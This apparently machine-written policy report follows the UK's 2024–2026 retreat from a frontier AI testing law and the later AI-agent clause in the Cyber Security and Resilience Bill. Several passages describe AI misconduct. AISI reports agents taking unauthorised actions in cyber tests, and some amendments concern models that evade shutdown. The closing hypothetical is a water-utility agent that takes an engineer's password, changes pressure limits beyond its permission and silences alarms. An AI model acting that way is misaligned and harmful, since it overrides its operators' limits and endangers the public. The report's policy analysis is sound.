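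But that is a reason to delay only a copyright law. A duty to show AISI a new model before release does not depend on whether the developer paid for the novels in its training data, and the two subjects mostly have different experts. Ministers could have legislated for testing first and copyright later. Bryant argued for dealing with the different parts of copyright together, but neither he nor Kyle explained to Parliament why safety legislation had to wait for copyright.

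Combining AI safety and copyright in one bill also hurt its chances of passing. A narrow frontier bill had few active opponents in Britain, but a bill that covered copyright would face opposition from the creative industries, the AI companies, or perhaps both. Failure to compromise on copyright would now delay the safety provisions too.

There may have been a tactical reason. Each bill takes time in both Houses, so business managers in government tend to prefer one bill on a subject to two. Bryant said that there were "plenty of other priorities for legislation". A sceptic would add that it is easier for ministers to say in public that they are writing a better bill than that they are worried about Donald Trump. Kyle's explanation and the sceptic's could both be true. But the wider scope cannot explain the first delay, because in February ministers were still describing a bill about frontier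 models alone.

### From Kyle to Kendall

In early September, Starmer reshuffled his cabinet, moving Kyle to the business department and replacing him as technology secretary with Kendall, previously the work and pensions secretary. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* noted that Kyle was leaving amid growing criticism over the undelivered AI law. Two days before his move, he had told an audience at Mansion House that AI could help Britain cut red tape and overtake its rivals. PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025), an opinion piece published on 9 September, urged Kendall to take the opportunity to deliver the bill at last.

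New ministers are often less committed to their predecessors' promises. Kyle had announced the policy in opposition and argued for it in public, so dropping it would have caused him some embarrassment. Kendall had made no speeches in favour of it and had a large portfolio to learn. She told MPs in December that Starmer had chosen her for her experience of reforming public services.

The reshuffle probably made it easier to give up the bill, but the government had begun to retreat from it earlier. Both postponements happened under Kyle, who had been in charge for fourteen months without publishing even a consultation. Vallance, the minister who had spoken most about the bill in Parliament, stayed on after the reshuffle. When Onwurah asked Kendall where her vision differed from Kyle's, Kendall replied that the two were "completely in alignment", apart from her wish to see more women in technology.

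### The AI Growth Lab

Within seven weeks of Kendall taking over, her department published a detailed proposal for a law about AI, but it would relax rules. The proposal, DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), was published on 21 October as a call for evidence, with responses due by 7 January 2026.

The Growth Lab would be a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out new products under supervision. Most British sandboxes only give advice, but this one could also temporarily exempt selected companies from rules that stood in the way of an AI product. The department gave the example of X-rays and CT scans. Regulations require an identifiable, registered professional to take legal responsibility for each exposure and for interpreting the result, so an AI system may assist a radiologist but cannot replace one. If a system became as accurate as a human, the Lab could let a hospital use it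 without a radiologist for a limited period, and officials could study the results.

An Act of Parliament would give ministers a general power to create sandboxes, and they would set up each one through secondary legislation naming the rules it could suspend. Every company would need a licence with its own safeguards, and the Lab could end a trial at any time. If a trial succeeded, ministers might use secondary legislation again to make the change permanent for everyone. The Act would list "red lines", rules that no sandbox could suspend, and the department expected these to include consumer protection, safety, workers' rights and intellectual property. It had not decided whether central government or the existing regulators should run the scheme.

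Baroness Lloyd said in a written answer on 4 November, recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the trials would provide evidence for regulatory reform. The department also expected companies in the Lab's scheme to attract 6.6 times as much investment as they would without it. Such figures may overstate a sandbox's effect, because organisers choose promising companies, which attract investors anyway.

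The Growth Lab fits the government's existing approach of regulating AI by its use, and it does not conflict with a frontier AI law. A minister could reasonably want to relax an outdated rule about radiology while making OpenAI submit its models for testing. But the proposal weakens two possible excuses for the delay, because it shows that the department could work out an AI law in some detail, including the division between primary and secondary legislation, and was willing to ask for parliamentary time for one. In the fifteen months since the 2024 King's Speech, the department had published nothing comparable about frontier models. One likely reason is that it is easier to persuade companies, the Treasury and Washington to support a plan that lifts restrictions.

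### Kendall's answer in December

Kendall gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2025, exactly a year after Kyle had described the frontier AI bill to it. In the transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), she named growth as her first priority and the reform of public services as her second. Her third was to keep children safe online and give workers the skills they would need.

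The AI bill came up only at question 81 of 83, when the session had overrun. Onwurah asked for a yes or no answer on whether there would be one. Kendall said she was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act "rather than a big all-encompassing Bill". Onwurah said that sounded like a no and moved on.

Hersey (2025), in *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill*, took Kendall to mean that there would be no overarching AI bill in the session due to begin in mid-2026. According to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), Politico had already reported that the bill looked very unlikely, and Kendall had all but confirmed it. Ministers hoped instead to deal with some harms from AI through online safety law. Kendall told the committee her officials had found that the Online Safety Act did not cover every AI chatbot, and that she would legislate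 to close the gap if necessary.

Taken literally, she had not ruled out the law that Labour promised in 2024, which was meant to apply to a few companies and one kind of technology. The all-encompassing bill she rejected was closer to the enlarged bill of June 2025. But the areas she mentioned in her answer were growth, regulatory issues and the protection of children. She did not mention frontier models or AISI there, and the committee did not ask her whether a narrow bill on them was still possible.

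Kendall was much more specific about copyright. She said that three of four technical working groups had already met, and that she would report on progress before Parliament's Christmas break and in full by 18 March. She laid the progress statement before Parliament on 15 December, four days before the legal deadline (Kendall, 2025). Peers had got that deadline into the data bill, though not their transparency rules. The frontier AI bill still depended on ministers' promises, none of which now included a date.

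## December 2025 to summer 2026: a testing law considered and lost

Liz Kendall told a committee that she did not want "a big all-encompassing Bill" on AI. A week later, MPs spent ninety minutes pressing one of her junior ministers for an AI bill. Ministers continued to avoid promising one, and the King's Speech of May 2026 did not mention AI. But on 18 September 2026, two months after Keir Starmer's government ended, the Guardian reported that his senior ministers had begun work on an AI safety law with compulsory pre-release testing, and that the work had lapsed in the government's final months.

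### The Commons debate of 10 December

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) notes that a minister must reply to debates there, but MPs cannot vote on the topic. Mohamed was mainly worried that AI systems could directly harm or kill people, including by escaping human control. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*, he said that AISI did essential work but relied on companies' goodwill, and that a sandwich faced more regulation than an AI company. He asked for an AI bill that all parties could support.

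Several MPs agreed with him but did not all want the same bill. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, came closest to the 2024 promise. She asked for compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release and for companies to be open about safety, and she doubted the government's claim that companies were keeping to their international agreements. Shockat Adam, another independent, wanted a stronger statutory remit for AISI and a return to its work on bias. He also warned that intense lobbying had killed a bill on catastrophic risks in California, and that Britain would face the same. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely. He asked Britain to bring the United States and China together to discuss it.

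MPs spent much of the remaining time on deepfakes, scams, the use of novels as training data, and chatbots that give children dangerous advice. A law making OpenAI show its models to AISI would do little about most of these problems. A minister listening could fairly conclude that MPs wanted action on AI, but would have struggled to tell which clauses most of them would vote for.

Some speakers were wary of regulating the technology at all. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, compared it to regulating the wheel instead of the car. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, attacked the government's inconsistency and said that uncertainty was putting off investors. But he also warned against following the EU and did not ask ministers to introduce the bill they had promised.

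In December Kanishka Narayan, replying to his first Westminster Hall debate, repeated that the government would regulate the vast majority of AI at the point of use. On the bill, he said he could not predict future sessions but would keep Parliament updated on "the timings of any consultation ahead of bringing forward any legislation". The government had promised in January to consult "shortly", but Narayan did not commit to holding a consultation.

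### ControlAI's campaign

The day before the debate, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* covered a Guardian report that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The non-profit ControlAI ran the campaign, and its *Campaign Statement* sets out the short text that supporters sign. They agree that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security and call on the government to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

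The wording was clever because the signatories were asking Labour only to do what it had already said it would do. It also attracted people who might have objected to a broader AI law. The signatories included Viscount Camrose, Sunak's former minister for AI, who had warned in 2024 about development moving offshore; Baroness Kidron, who had led the fight over copyright; and Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative former minister.

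*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 125 supporters of the campaign by 5 May 2026. Of these, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and could not vote on a Westminster bill. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, which makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The campaign had recruited them in less than a year and a half, almost entirely by approaching strangers, which is impressive for a small organisation. But 46 MPs from several parties cannot force a government with a large majority to act, and signing a statement is far easier than voting against one's own party.

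ControlAI also had a full draft bill written with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. Officials would still have had to settle costs and enforcement and get other departments to agree before it could become government policy, but the draft suggests that ministers could have had a text to debate fairly quickly if they had wanted one.

The department told campaigners that "AI is already regulated in the UK", the Christian charity CARE reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A spokesperson added that the government's position had not changed. The data protection, equality and consumer laws that apply to AI also applied in July 2024, when ministers nonetheless decided that the developers of the most powerful models needed extra duties.

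### Lord Holmes's wider bill

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023, before Labour took office. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister, and such bills seldom become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. Fieldfisher's *UK AI (Regulation) Bill scrapped for now* (2024) describes a short bill whose main purpose was to create an "AI Authority" to oversee regulation across the economy, guided by a set of principles. The bill fell when Parliament was dissolved on 30 May 2024, according to Kennedys' *The future of UK AI regulation*.

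Holmes was still making the case in June 2026, when he secured an hour's debate in the Lords on a cross-sector AI bill. His first example of harm was a young person rejected for a job by an AI system without knowing that AI was involved. He wanted "AI responsible officers" across business and labelling to help copyright owners.

Holmes's plan and the frontier AI bill would therefore affect largely different groups. His plan would place duties on thousands of firms that use AI, which Kyle had ruled out in 2024, while the frontier bill would bind a handful of developers. An argument for one is not automatically an argument for the other. In the June debate, ministers more or less rejected Holmes's approach as too broad without answering the argument for the narrower bill.

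### What the polls measured

Campaigners for both kinds of law said the public supported them. In December, Dodds said research by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, had found that proper regulation would make 72% of people more comfortable with AI. In the June debate, a peer who advises the law firm DLA Piper said the Ada Lovelace Institute had also found that 89% of people supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and that 48% rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

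Neither speaker gave the sample size, date, question wording or funder. The Ada Lovelace Institute had itself urged ministers in 2024 to introduce the bill as soon as practicable. That is no reason to dismiss its numbers, but wording matters a great deal in polls like these, because few people would say they feel less comfortable when something is "properly" regulated.

The 48% is the most informative of the three figures because it comes from a question that mentions a reason not to regulate. Nearly nine in ten people liked the idea of a regulator, but slightly under half rejected lighter rules when the question included a comparison with other countries. Some of the rest may have had no opinion, so a majority did not necessarily want lighter rules. Still, the difference shows that support for regulation in general is a poor guide to how people would feel about a law that ministers described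 as a threat to investment.

None of the three findings, as the speakers gave them, was about frontier models or pre-release testing. They also left out how much people cared. A government can safely ignore something that 89% of voters support if hardly any of them would change their vote over it. In 2026 Starmer had more urgent reasons to worry about voters.

### A King's Speech without AI

By March 2026, officials no longer expected an AI-focused bill in the King's Speech in May, according to a Financial Times report summarised by PYMNTS, a payments and technology news site. The Financial Times also reported that any change in the law might wait until 2027. The reason given was copyright. The government's consultation had shown widespread disagreement with its proposals, and ministers wanted more evidence and more talks with the industries involved.

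It is unclear whether officials still saw safety and copyright as parts of a single bill. If they did, the copyright dispute was now delaying rules on dangerous capabilities.

The King opened Parliament on 13 May. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) does not mention AI, though the 2024 speech had tentatively promised legislation. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* counted 37 bills and found no plans for further regulation of AI. Joe Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the bill "conspicuously absent" and contrasted its absence with the government's repeated commitments to some form of AI law.

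Two of the 37 bills did matter for AI. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was already going through the Commons, and ministers would add a clause on AI agents to it in October. The King said the Regulating for Growth Bill would "reduce the burden of unnecessary regulation through innovation". It would create powers to set up regulatory sandboxes across the economy, the main idea behind the AI Growth Lab.

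The department first proposed the Growth Lab in October 2025, when it asked for views on the idea, and the proposal was in the King's Speech less than seven months later. The frontier AI bill had been government policy for 22 months and had not reached consultation. Copyright may explain part of the difference, but the department and the business managers could evidently move quickly on AI when they wanted to.

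### What ministers said about the missing bill

A Labour peer who supported ControlAI's campaign raised the omission three weeks later, in Holmes's debate on 4 June, asking why the government had dropped an "important policy" in favour of a weaker approach. The minister replied that AI was a general-purpose technology, so most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. The transcript is in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*.

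With seven minutes left, a Conservative peer told the minister that he still had not heard why the government had changed its mind, and invited her to use the time to explain. She said that regulators understood their own sectors, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition, and that laws such as the Online Safety Act already covered some uses of AI.

This is a decent argument against Holmes's AI Authority. A regulator that knows medicines is probably a better judge of a diagnostic tool than a general AI office would be. But it does not explain why ministers had dropped the frontier AI bill. The minister was defending the treatment of "most" AI systems, and the promised law was meant only for the few most powerful. Sunak's ministers had admitted in February 2024 that regulating by use leaves the developer of a general-purpose model without an obvious regulator. When Holmes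 asked the minister what happened in a field with no competent regulator, she answered that consistency was not always the most important principle.

Peers in the debate also disagreed about what to conclude from Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. That spring the company had given the model to a limited group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone. Lord Tarassenko said that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. One Conservative peer took the limited release as proof that companies already have a commercial reason to be careful. The Labour peer argued that Anthropic had chosen to hold back and that a greedier company might not.

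Both are right about Anthropic, but the second argument matters more to the question of whether to legislate. A testing law would be mainly for companies that would not come forward voluntarily, and one developer's good behaviour is little evidence of how the next will behave. The first peer made a better point when he warned that red tape favours rich incumbents over small rivals, though a law limited to the handful of developers at the frontier would largely avoid that problem.

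Two days earlier, Donald Trump had set up a system for the federal government to vet powerful new models before their release, which gave peers who wanted a law a new argument. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, described the system as compulsory and asked whether Britain would follow. Lord Taylor thought it was voluntary and wanted Britain to go one step further. Either way, the American government now accepted that officials should look at models before release, so it was harder to argue that a British testing law would offend Washington on principle. Such a law would still be difficult, as the dispute over AISI's access to new models showed in September.

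Alexander also asked when the government would open its consultation on AI regulation. The minister did not say.

### The plan that lapsed

If the Guardian's report of 18 September is correct, senior ministers had been preparing a stronger law than the one Kyle described to MPs in December 2024. Newspapers had reported in February 2025 that ministers planned compulsory testing, but ministers had never set out those plans in Parliament.

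It is unclear how far the work had gone. "Begun work" can mean anything from a few meetings to detailed instructions for the lawyers who draft bills. The lack of a consultation suggests it was at an early stage, because ministers had said since July 2024 that they would consult before legislating. If they had started a consultation in June 2026, allowed the usual 12 weeks and then taken about a year to get a bill through Parliament, compulsory testing could hardly have begun before the second half of 2027.

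Mythos Preview is the most likely trigger. In the June debate the minister said that Anthropic had described the model as a significant step up in cyber capabilities, and that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were watching it carefully. A peer also quoted Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, who had recently said it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". Warnings from the security services tend to influence a prime minister more than petitions do. But the link to Mythos Preview is an inference from the timing, and it would be wrong if the work started before the spring.

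The minister's answers on 4 June are weak evidence against the report. When asked directly about regulation at the point of development and compulsory testing, she defended the existing approach. But she may not have known what her senior colleagues were discussing, or she may have known and been unable to say so, since ministers do not normally announce a policy before the cabinet has agreed it. Another reason to doubt the report is that people who have just lost office have an obvious motive for saying they were about to keep an awkward promise. Most plausibly, some senior ministers wanted a testing law and had asked for work on it, but the government as a whole had not decided to introduce one.

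### Burnham abolishes the department

Starmer was already in serious trouble when the King read out the government's programme. Joe Jones wrote that week that Starmer, prime minister "at the time of publication", faced his sternest political test yet. Andy Burnham, the former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced him on 20 July.

The change removed almost everyone in government who had spoken for the bill. Kendall left on the first day, as did Lord Vallance, who had answered most of the questions about the bill in the Lords. Burnham also sacked Kyle, by then the business secretary, and Rachel Reeves, the chancellor. Narayan stayed and became minister for AI.

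The next day Burnham abolished DSIT, which Sunak had created in February 2023. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) describes the split in full in *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026). Science and innovation went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, digital policy went to the culture department, and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments. Paul Jones reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* (2026) that Jonathan Reynolds would run the business department. The break-up was so hurried that Civil Service World could not say in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) which department would get the Government Digital Service, the team behind GOV.UK.

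AISI had been a unit of DSIT, so it also needed a new parent department. Narayan, who now spoke for AISI, worked across two departments. The government published his October speech on AI security, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), under both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) says that the government wanted a "stronger, more strategic centre" that would also drive economic growth across the country. By that logic, moving AI strategy to the Cabinet Office raised its status. A frontier AI law would involve the security services, the Treasury, the Foreign Office and the business department, and officials close to the prime minister are better placed to settle disputes among them than a fairly new department was. Huxiu reports that supporters of the break-up included Greg Clark,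 the former science minister who had pressed Michelle Donelan for an AI bill in 2023. He thought that DSIT had focused too much on AI and drifted away from the research that industry needed.

*Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) reports that technology leaders objected as soon as they heard that Burnham was considering the closure. According to Huxiu, their main complaints were that they would lose the one department that dealt with them as a sector, that the reorganisation would distract officials for at least a year, and that AI policy would be hard to coordinate across three departments. Past experience supports the second complaint. The Institute for Government, which researches how Whitehall works, puts the initial cost of a new or merged department at about £15 million and the cost of lost productivity at far more. An earlier business and energy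 department took two years to start working normally.

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, wrote that Burnham had "scattered" technology policy across government and that experts were divided about the change. Most of the public argument was about science, and hardly any was about the future of a possible AI testing law. DSIT's research budget was £13.9 billion in 2025–26, more than 200 times AISI's, and the loudest objections came from universities and the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences. They feared that a business department would neglect long-term research.

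The break-up does not seem to have stopped AISI's work, since AISI found and disclosed the incident in its cyber tests within two weeks of DSIT's closure. Its scientists can keep running tests while officials argue about which department AISI belongs to. An unpublished bill is easier to disrupt, because it consists mostly of agreements between particular people about what it should say, and Burnham had just replaced most of those people.

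Seven weeks earlier, Tarassenko had warned peers that a future government could repurpose AISI or shut it down overnight, because it was only a unit within DSIT. He had proposed a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which of these bills get time. Burnham kept AISI, but he could have closed or repurposed it without asking Parliament. The statutory footing Kyle had promised was meant to remove that freedom.

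### Turmoil or lack of priority?

The turmoil did happen, and its timing fits the Guardian's account. A prime minister fighting for his job has little attention for a law that would irritate American companies and win few votes. Officials who expect a new government, and then lose their department, have good reason to set unfinished policy aside.

But the bill had been left out of the government's legislative programme before this turmoil. The Financial Times reported in March that it would not be in the King's Speech, and in May Starmer's government included 37 other bills. Ministers had also held no consultation in 2025, when Starmer's position was much stronger and DSIT was intact. The turmoil can explain why an attempt to revive the bill failed, but not why the attempt came so late.

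The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, from the same programme, survived the change of prime minister because it had a published text and MPs had already done much of the work on it. Burnham scrapped the programme's digital ID scheme in his first week because he disliked it, even though the King's Speech in May had included a bill for it. A plan with no place in the speech, no text and no minister publicly committed to it was even easier to abandon, since Burnham could drop it without announcing anything or annoying anyone who had been counting on it.

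Burnham could also have taken up the proposal. He led the same party, elected on the same manifesto, and had kept the same minister for AI. His treatment of digital ID shows how fast he could change the government's programme when he cared about an issue. His stated priorities were the cost of living, giving more power to the regions and paying for social care. The proposal's low priority under both Starmer and Burnham therefore explains more of its failure than political turmoil does.

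People in government may also have simply disagreed about what the law should do. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Officials had been unable to settle either question since July 2024, and even a more stable government would have had to settle both before publishing a bill.

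## The 2026 clause on AI agents in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In October 2026, ministers were still struggling to agree on the scope of a frontier AI law when they added a clause about AI agents to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as changing a machine's settings or ordering spare parts. The clause would let ministers make rules for cases in which people may have lost control of an agent and the computer systems behind an essential service have been harmed. It is much narrower than the law Labour promised in 2024 because it applies after something has gone wrong, whereas a testing law would apply before a company released its model.

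### The regulations behind the bill

Ministers introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which Britain made to implement an EU directive and kept after leaving the EU.

The NIS Regulations protect services that people cannot easily do without. In a July 2026 Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister said they apply to operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. Those providers are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. All of these organisations must take proportionate steps to secure the systems they depend on and must report serious incidents. Each sector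 has a regulator that can inspect and fine them. For drinking water in England, the regulator is formally the environment secretary, but the Drinking Water Inspectorate carries out most of the regulator's work.

The bill extends the rules to data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT). It also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers", whose failure could disrupt an essential service badly enough to affect the economy or daily life. *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the newly covered companies fall under the rules if they provide the relevant services in Britain, wherever they are based.

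Regulated organisations would have to report an incident within 24 hours of learning about it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) notes that they would have to report some significant security breaches even if the service kept running. Under the bill as introduced, the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

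Making AI models does not put a developer in any of these categories. Google and Microsoft run search engines and cloud services, so the regulations already apply to them, but only to the security of those services. The regulations do not cover what a Google model does after a customer connects it to a pumping station. The customer must manage that risk, along with every other risk to its systems.

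Writing the rules this way made sense in 2018, when the main dangers were hackers and equipment failures. An AI agent can cause similar damage without either, because it has legitimate access to its owner's systems and may misuse that access while carrying out its assigned task.

### The "kill switch" amendments

Campaigners saw early on that they could use the bill to regulate AI. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists PauseAI UK, which wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, among the groups that had sent written evidence to the Commons committee on the bill by early February 2026.

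In June, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over AI, the kind journalists call a kill switch. The Commons sent the bill to the Lords on 17 June without these powers. Several other proposals that month concerned foreign influence. One new clause, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have made ministers review the risks of foreign states owning companies the regulations cover. MPs voted 255 to 77 against another, which called for a strategy to reduce the dangers of relying on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

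In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a new clause that would have allowed regulations giving a minister the last-resort power to order the shutdown of a data centre or a widely used AI system in an emergency (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something had compromised a regulated organisation's systems, that AI had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The clause defined such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

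The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. Data centres and AI providers would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular drills. Anyone who failed to make these preparations could have gone to prison for up to two years. After a shutdown, data centres and AI providers could not have restarted until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent a similar one.

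The preparations were probably the most useful part. The bill already allowed ministers to direct regulated organisations on national security grounds, and data centres were about to be regulated too. But an order to shut down a large AI system would achieve little if nobody had worked out how to do it safely or whom to contact outside working hours.

A British kill switch would also have had limited reach. American companies run many of their models in data centres abroad, and those models would have kept running after ministers cut off the British service. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reported the related objection that British firms also needed to depend less on foreign technology.

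### The plans for AISI

Kidron also proposed a new clause setting "red lines" for AI products that counted as digital services under the NIS Regulations. Providers would have had to show that their products could not, among other things, evade shutdown, copy themselves dangerously, greatly speed up attacks on critical infrastructure, or help hostile groups develop weapons for such attacks. AISI would have had to assess and approve each product before anyone could offer it in Britain.

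The clause went further than anything Labour had promised, and it would have been very hard to apply. By the end of 2025, AISI had defeated the safeguards of every system it had tested, so it might have had to refuse every frontier model the clause covered.

It was unclear which models those were. Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list of regulated digital services. This was a probing amendment, meant mainly to make the minister explain the bill. She wanted to know whether large language models and chatbots were already on the list. Lord Birt wanted to go further and add software companies in general.

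Lord Clement-Jones proposed a further clause giving AISI powers to set and enforce standards and to carry out inspections. The clause's title appears in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. These powers would have given AISI much of the statutory footing that Peter Kyle had promised in July 2024, through a bill already in the parliamentary timetable. They were also closer to ordinary regulation than Kidron's red lines, because an inspector can demand better safeguards without certifying that a model is incapable of harm.

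Baroness Lloyd, the minister handling the bill in the Lords, refused the peers' AI amendments in Grand Committee. Her refusal was enough to stop them, because a Grand Committee can agree to an amendment only if nobody present objects. Ministers had defended the bill's limited reach since July, when peers heard at second reading that "we regulate only where we must" and the minister described the NIS Regulations as a targeted measure to protect essential services.

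That argument is a good reason not to use the bill to license chatbots, most of which have no role in essential services, but a weaker reason not to give AISI an inspection power, which Parliament could have limited to AI in those services. It also supports putting the wider powers in a different bill, but the government had not published one.

Lloyd's own amendments, meanwhile, would let ministers give directions to organisations that run essential services if a supplier's product, British or foreign, could endanger national security. A direction could forbid an organisation to use the product or make it remove one already installed. Because the direction would bind the customer, a minister could stop a power company from using an American AI model but could not use the direction to make the developer change it.

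### Between September and October

On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He promised to discuss proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. The government published its amendment a week later, on 19 October.

Ministers already knew about the danger when they refused the peers' amendments. In early August, AISI had disclosed the agents' unauthorised actions in its cyber tests. On 7 September, Narayan himself had told MPs that frontier agents were increasingly able to act on their own. The change between September and October was therefore in ministers' willingness to act on agents.

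Parliamentary procedure probably explains much of the timing. At report stage, unlike in Grand Committee, peers can vote on amendments, and the government has no majority in the Lords. Ministers who expect a difficult vote often propose a milder version of what their critics want. An amendment about AI agents let the government respond to concerns about loss of control without accepting a kill switch or making AISI a regulator.

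Outside events may have helped. Ministers faced pressure that autumn from an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and from MPs who wanted a full AI safety bill. They may also have felt freer to act after Washington reportedly dropped its objection to AISI's early access to American models, though the measure they chose required little of the companies in that dispute.

Narayan's statement also admitted that the government had no finished plan for a serious incident. He said officials were "taking the first steps" towards one with the National Cyber Security Centre, the culture department and AISI. It made sense to develop the plan alongside the legal powers, because officials cannot contain an incident they don't know about.

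### How the clause would work

The clause lets ministers create duties through secondary legislation. It does not itself impose a duty on anyone who uses an AI agent, so its effect will depend on regulations ministers have yet to draft.

Ministers can use the power in connection with a compromise of a network or information system that may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. In cyber security, a compromise means harm to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. For example, an agent would compromise a hospital's records if it deleted them, altered them or sent them to a stranger.

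The words "may be" matter because the cause of an agent's behaviour is often unclear at first. An agent that deletes a database might have misinterpreted an instruction, correctly followed a bad one, or obeyed a command that a criminal had hidden in a document. If regulators had to prove a loss of control before they could act, they could not start the investigation needed to prove it.

The clause leaves its definitions to regulations, and some will be difficult to draft. Many ordinary programs act automatically, so a loose definition of an AI agent could include a thermostat, while a strict one could miss a chatbot that a company has connected to its email. "Control" is even harder to define. If a criminal sends an AI agent to break into a power station and it does as instructed, the criminal has not lost control of it. If the criminal instead tricks the power station's own agent into giving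 them access, the station has lost control of its agent to the criminal. Regulations will have to settle whether the clause covers both cases.

The regulations could also provide for inspections, tests and penalties. Testing would be especially useful because the record of one incident doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave. In AISI's incident, agents misbehaved in only a small share of the runs of the same challenge. A regulator that could have an agent tested repeatedly after an incident would learn whether the misbehaviour was rare or frequent.

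Narayan had given examples on 12 October of what the government wanted from a stronger regime:

- **Reports of near misses.** An agent might try to switch off an alarm and fail because it lacked permission. No customer would notice, but other operators using the same agent would want to know.
- **Less risk from AI across organisations.** He did not say how. Regulations might require a person to approve certain actions, for example, or limit the passwords an agent can reach.
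- **A proper understanding of incidents, with lessons shared.** Investigators would need the agent's instructions and a record of its actions, which companies might otherwise delete.

The bill already covers some near misses. Its definition of an incident includes events "capable of having" an adverse effect, which Baroness Neville-Jones had proposed narrowing to events likely to have one. Specific rules for agents would still help, because a manager may treat a blocked command as proof that the security worked and see no reason to report it.

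Alongside the amendment, the government proposed that information be shared abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports both changes. Under this limit, Britain could still share its findings with the United States, where most leading developers are based.

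Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and Parliament must approve them, but Parliament could only accept or reject the ministers' definition of an agent. Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. In July the Lords committee that examines such powers had criticised other powers in the bill, including one that would let ministers change the scrutiny rules for codes of practice. Clement-Jones had also proposed at least eight weeks of public consultation on several kinds of regulation under the bill.

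### An AI agent at a water company

Suppose a company that supplies drinking water to a million people in England uses an AI agent to run its pumps. A British software firm built the agent on an American developer's model. The water company tells the agent to reduce electricity costs and permits it to change pump schedules but not pressure limits.

One night the agent calculates that lowering the pressure could save more money. It finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance log, uses it to change the limits, and silences the alarms that follow. Thousands of homes lose their water supply before an employee notices and takes the agent offline.

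Even without the new clause, the updated NIS Regulations would require the water company to send its regulator a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours. The National Cyber Security Centre would also receive the notices. The regulator could ask why a password was in a log that the agent could read. The company could be fined if it had not taken proportionate steps to protect its systems, and it would have a weak defence in arguing that its own software had gained the unauthorised access.

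The new clause would matter because this compromise may well be due to a loss of control. The agent had permission to do one thing and used someone else's identity to do another. Depending on the regulations, the company might have to keep the agent's records, let inspectors examine it, and have it tested for whether it would steal a password again. The company might also have to report an earlier failed attempt by the agent to do the same thing.

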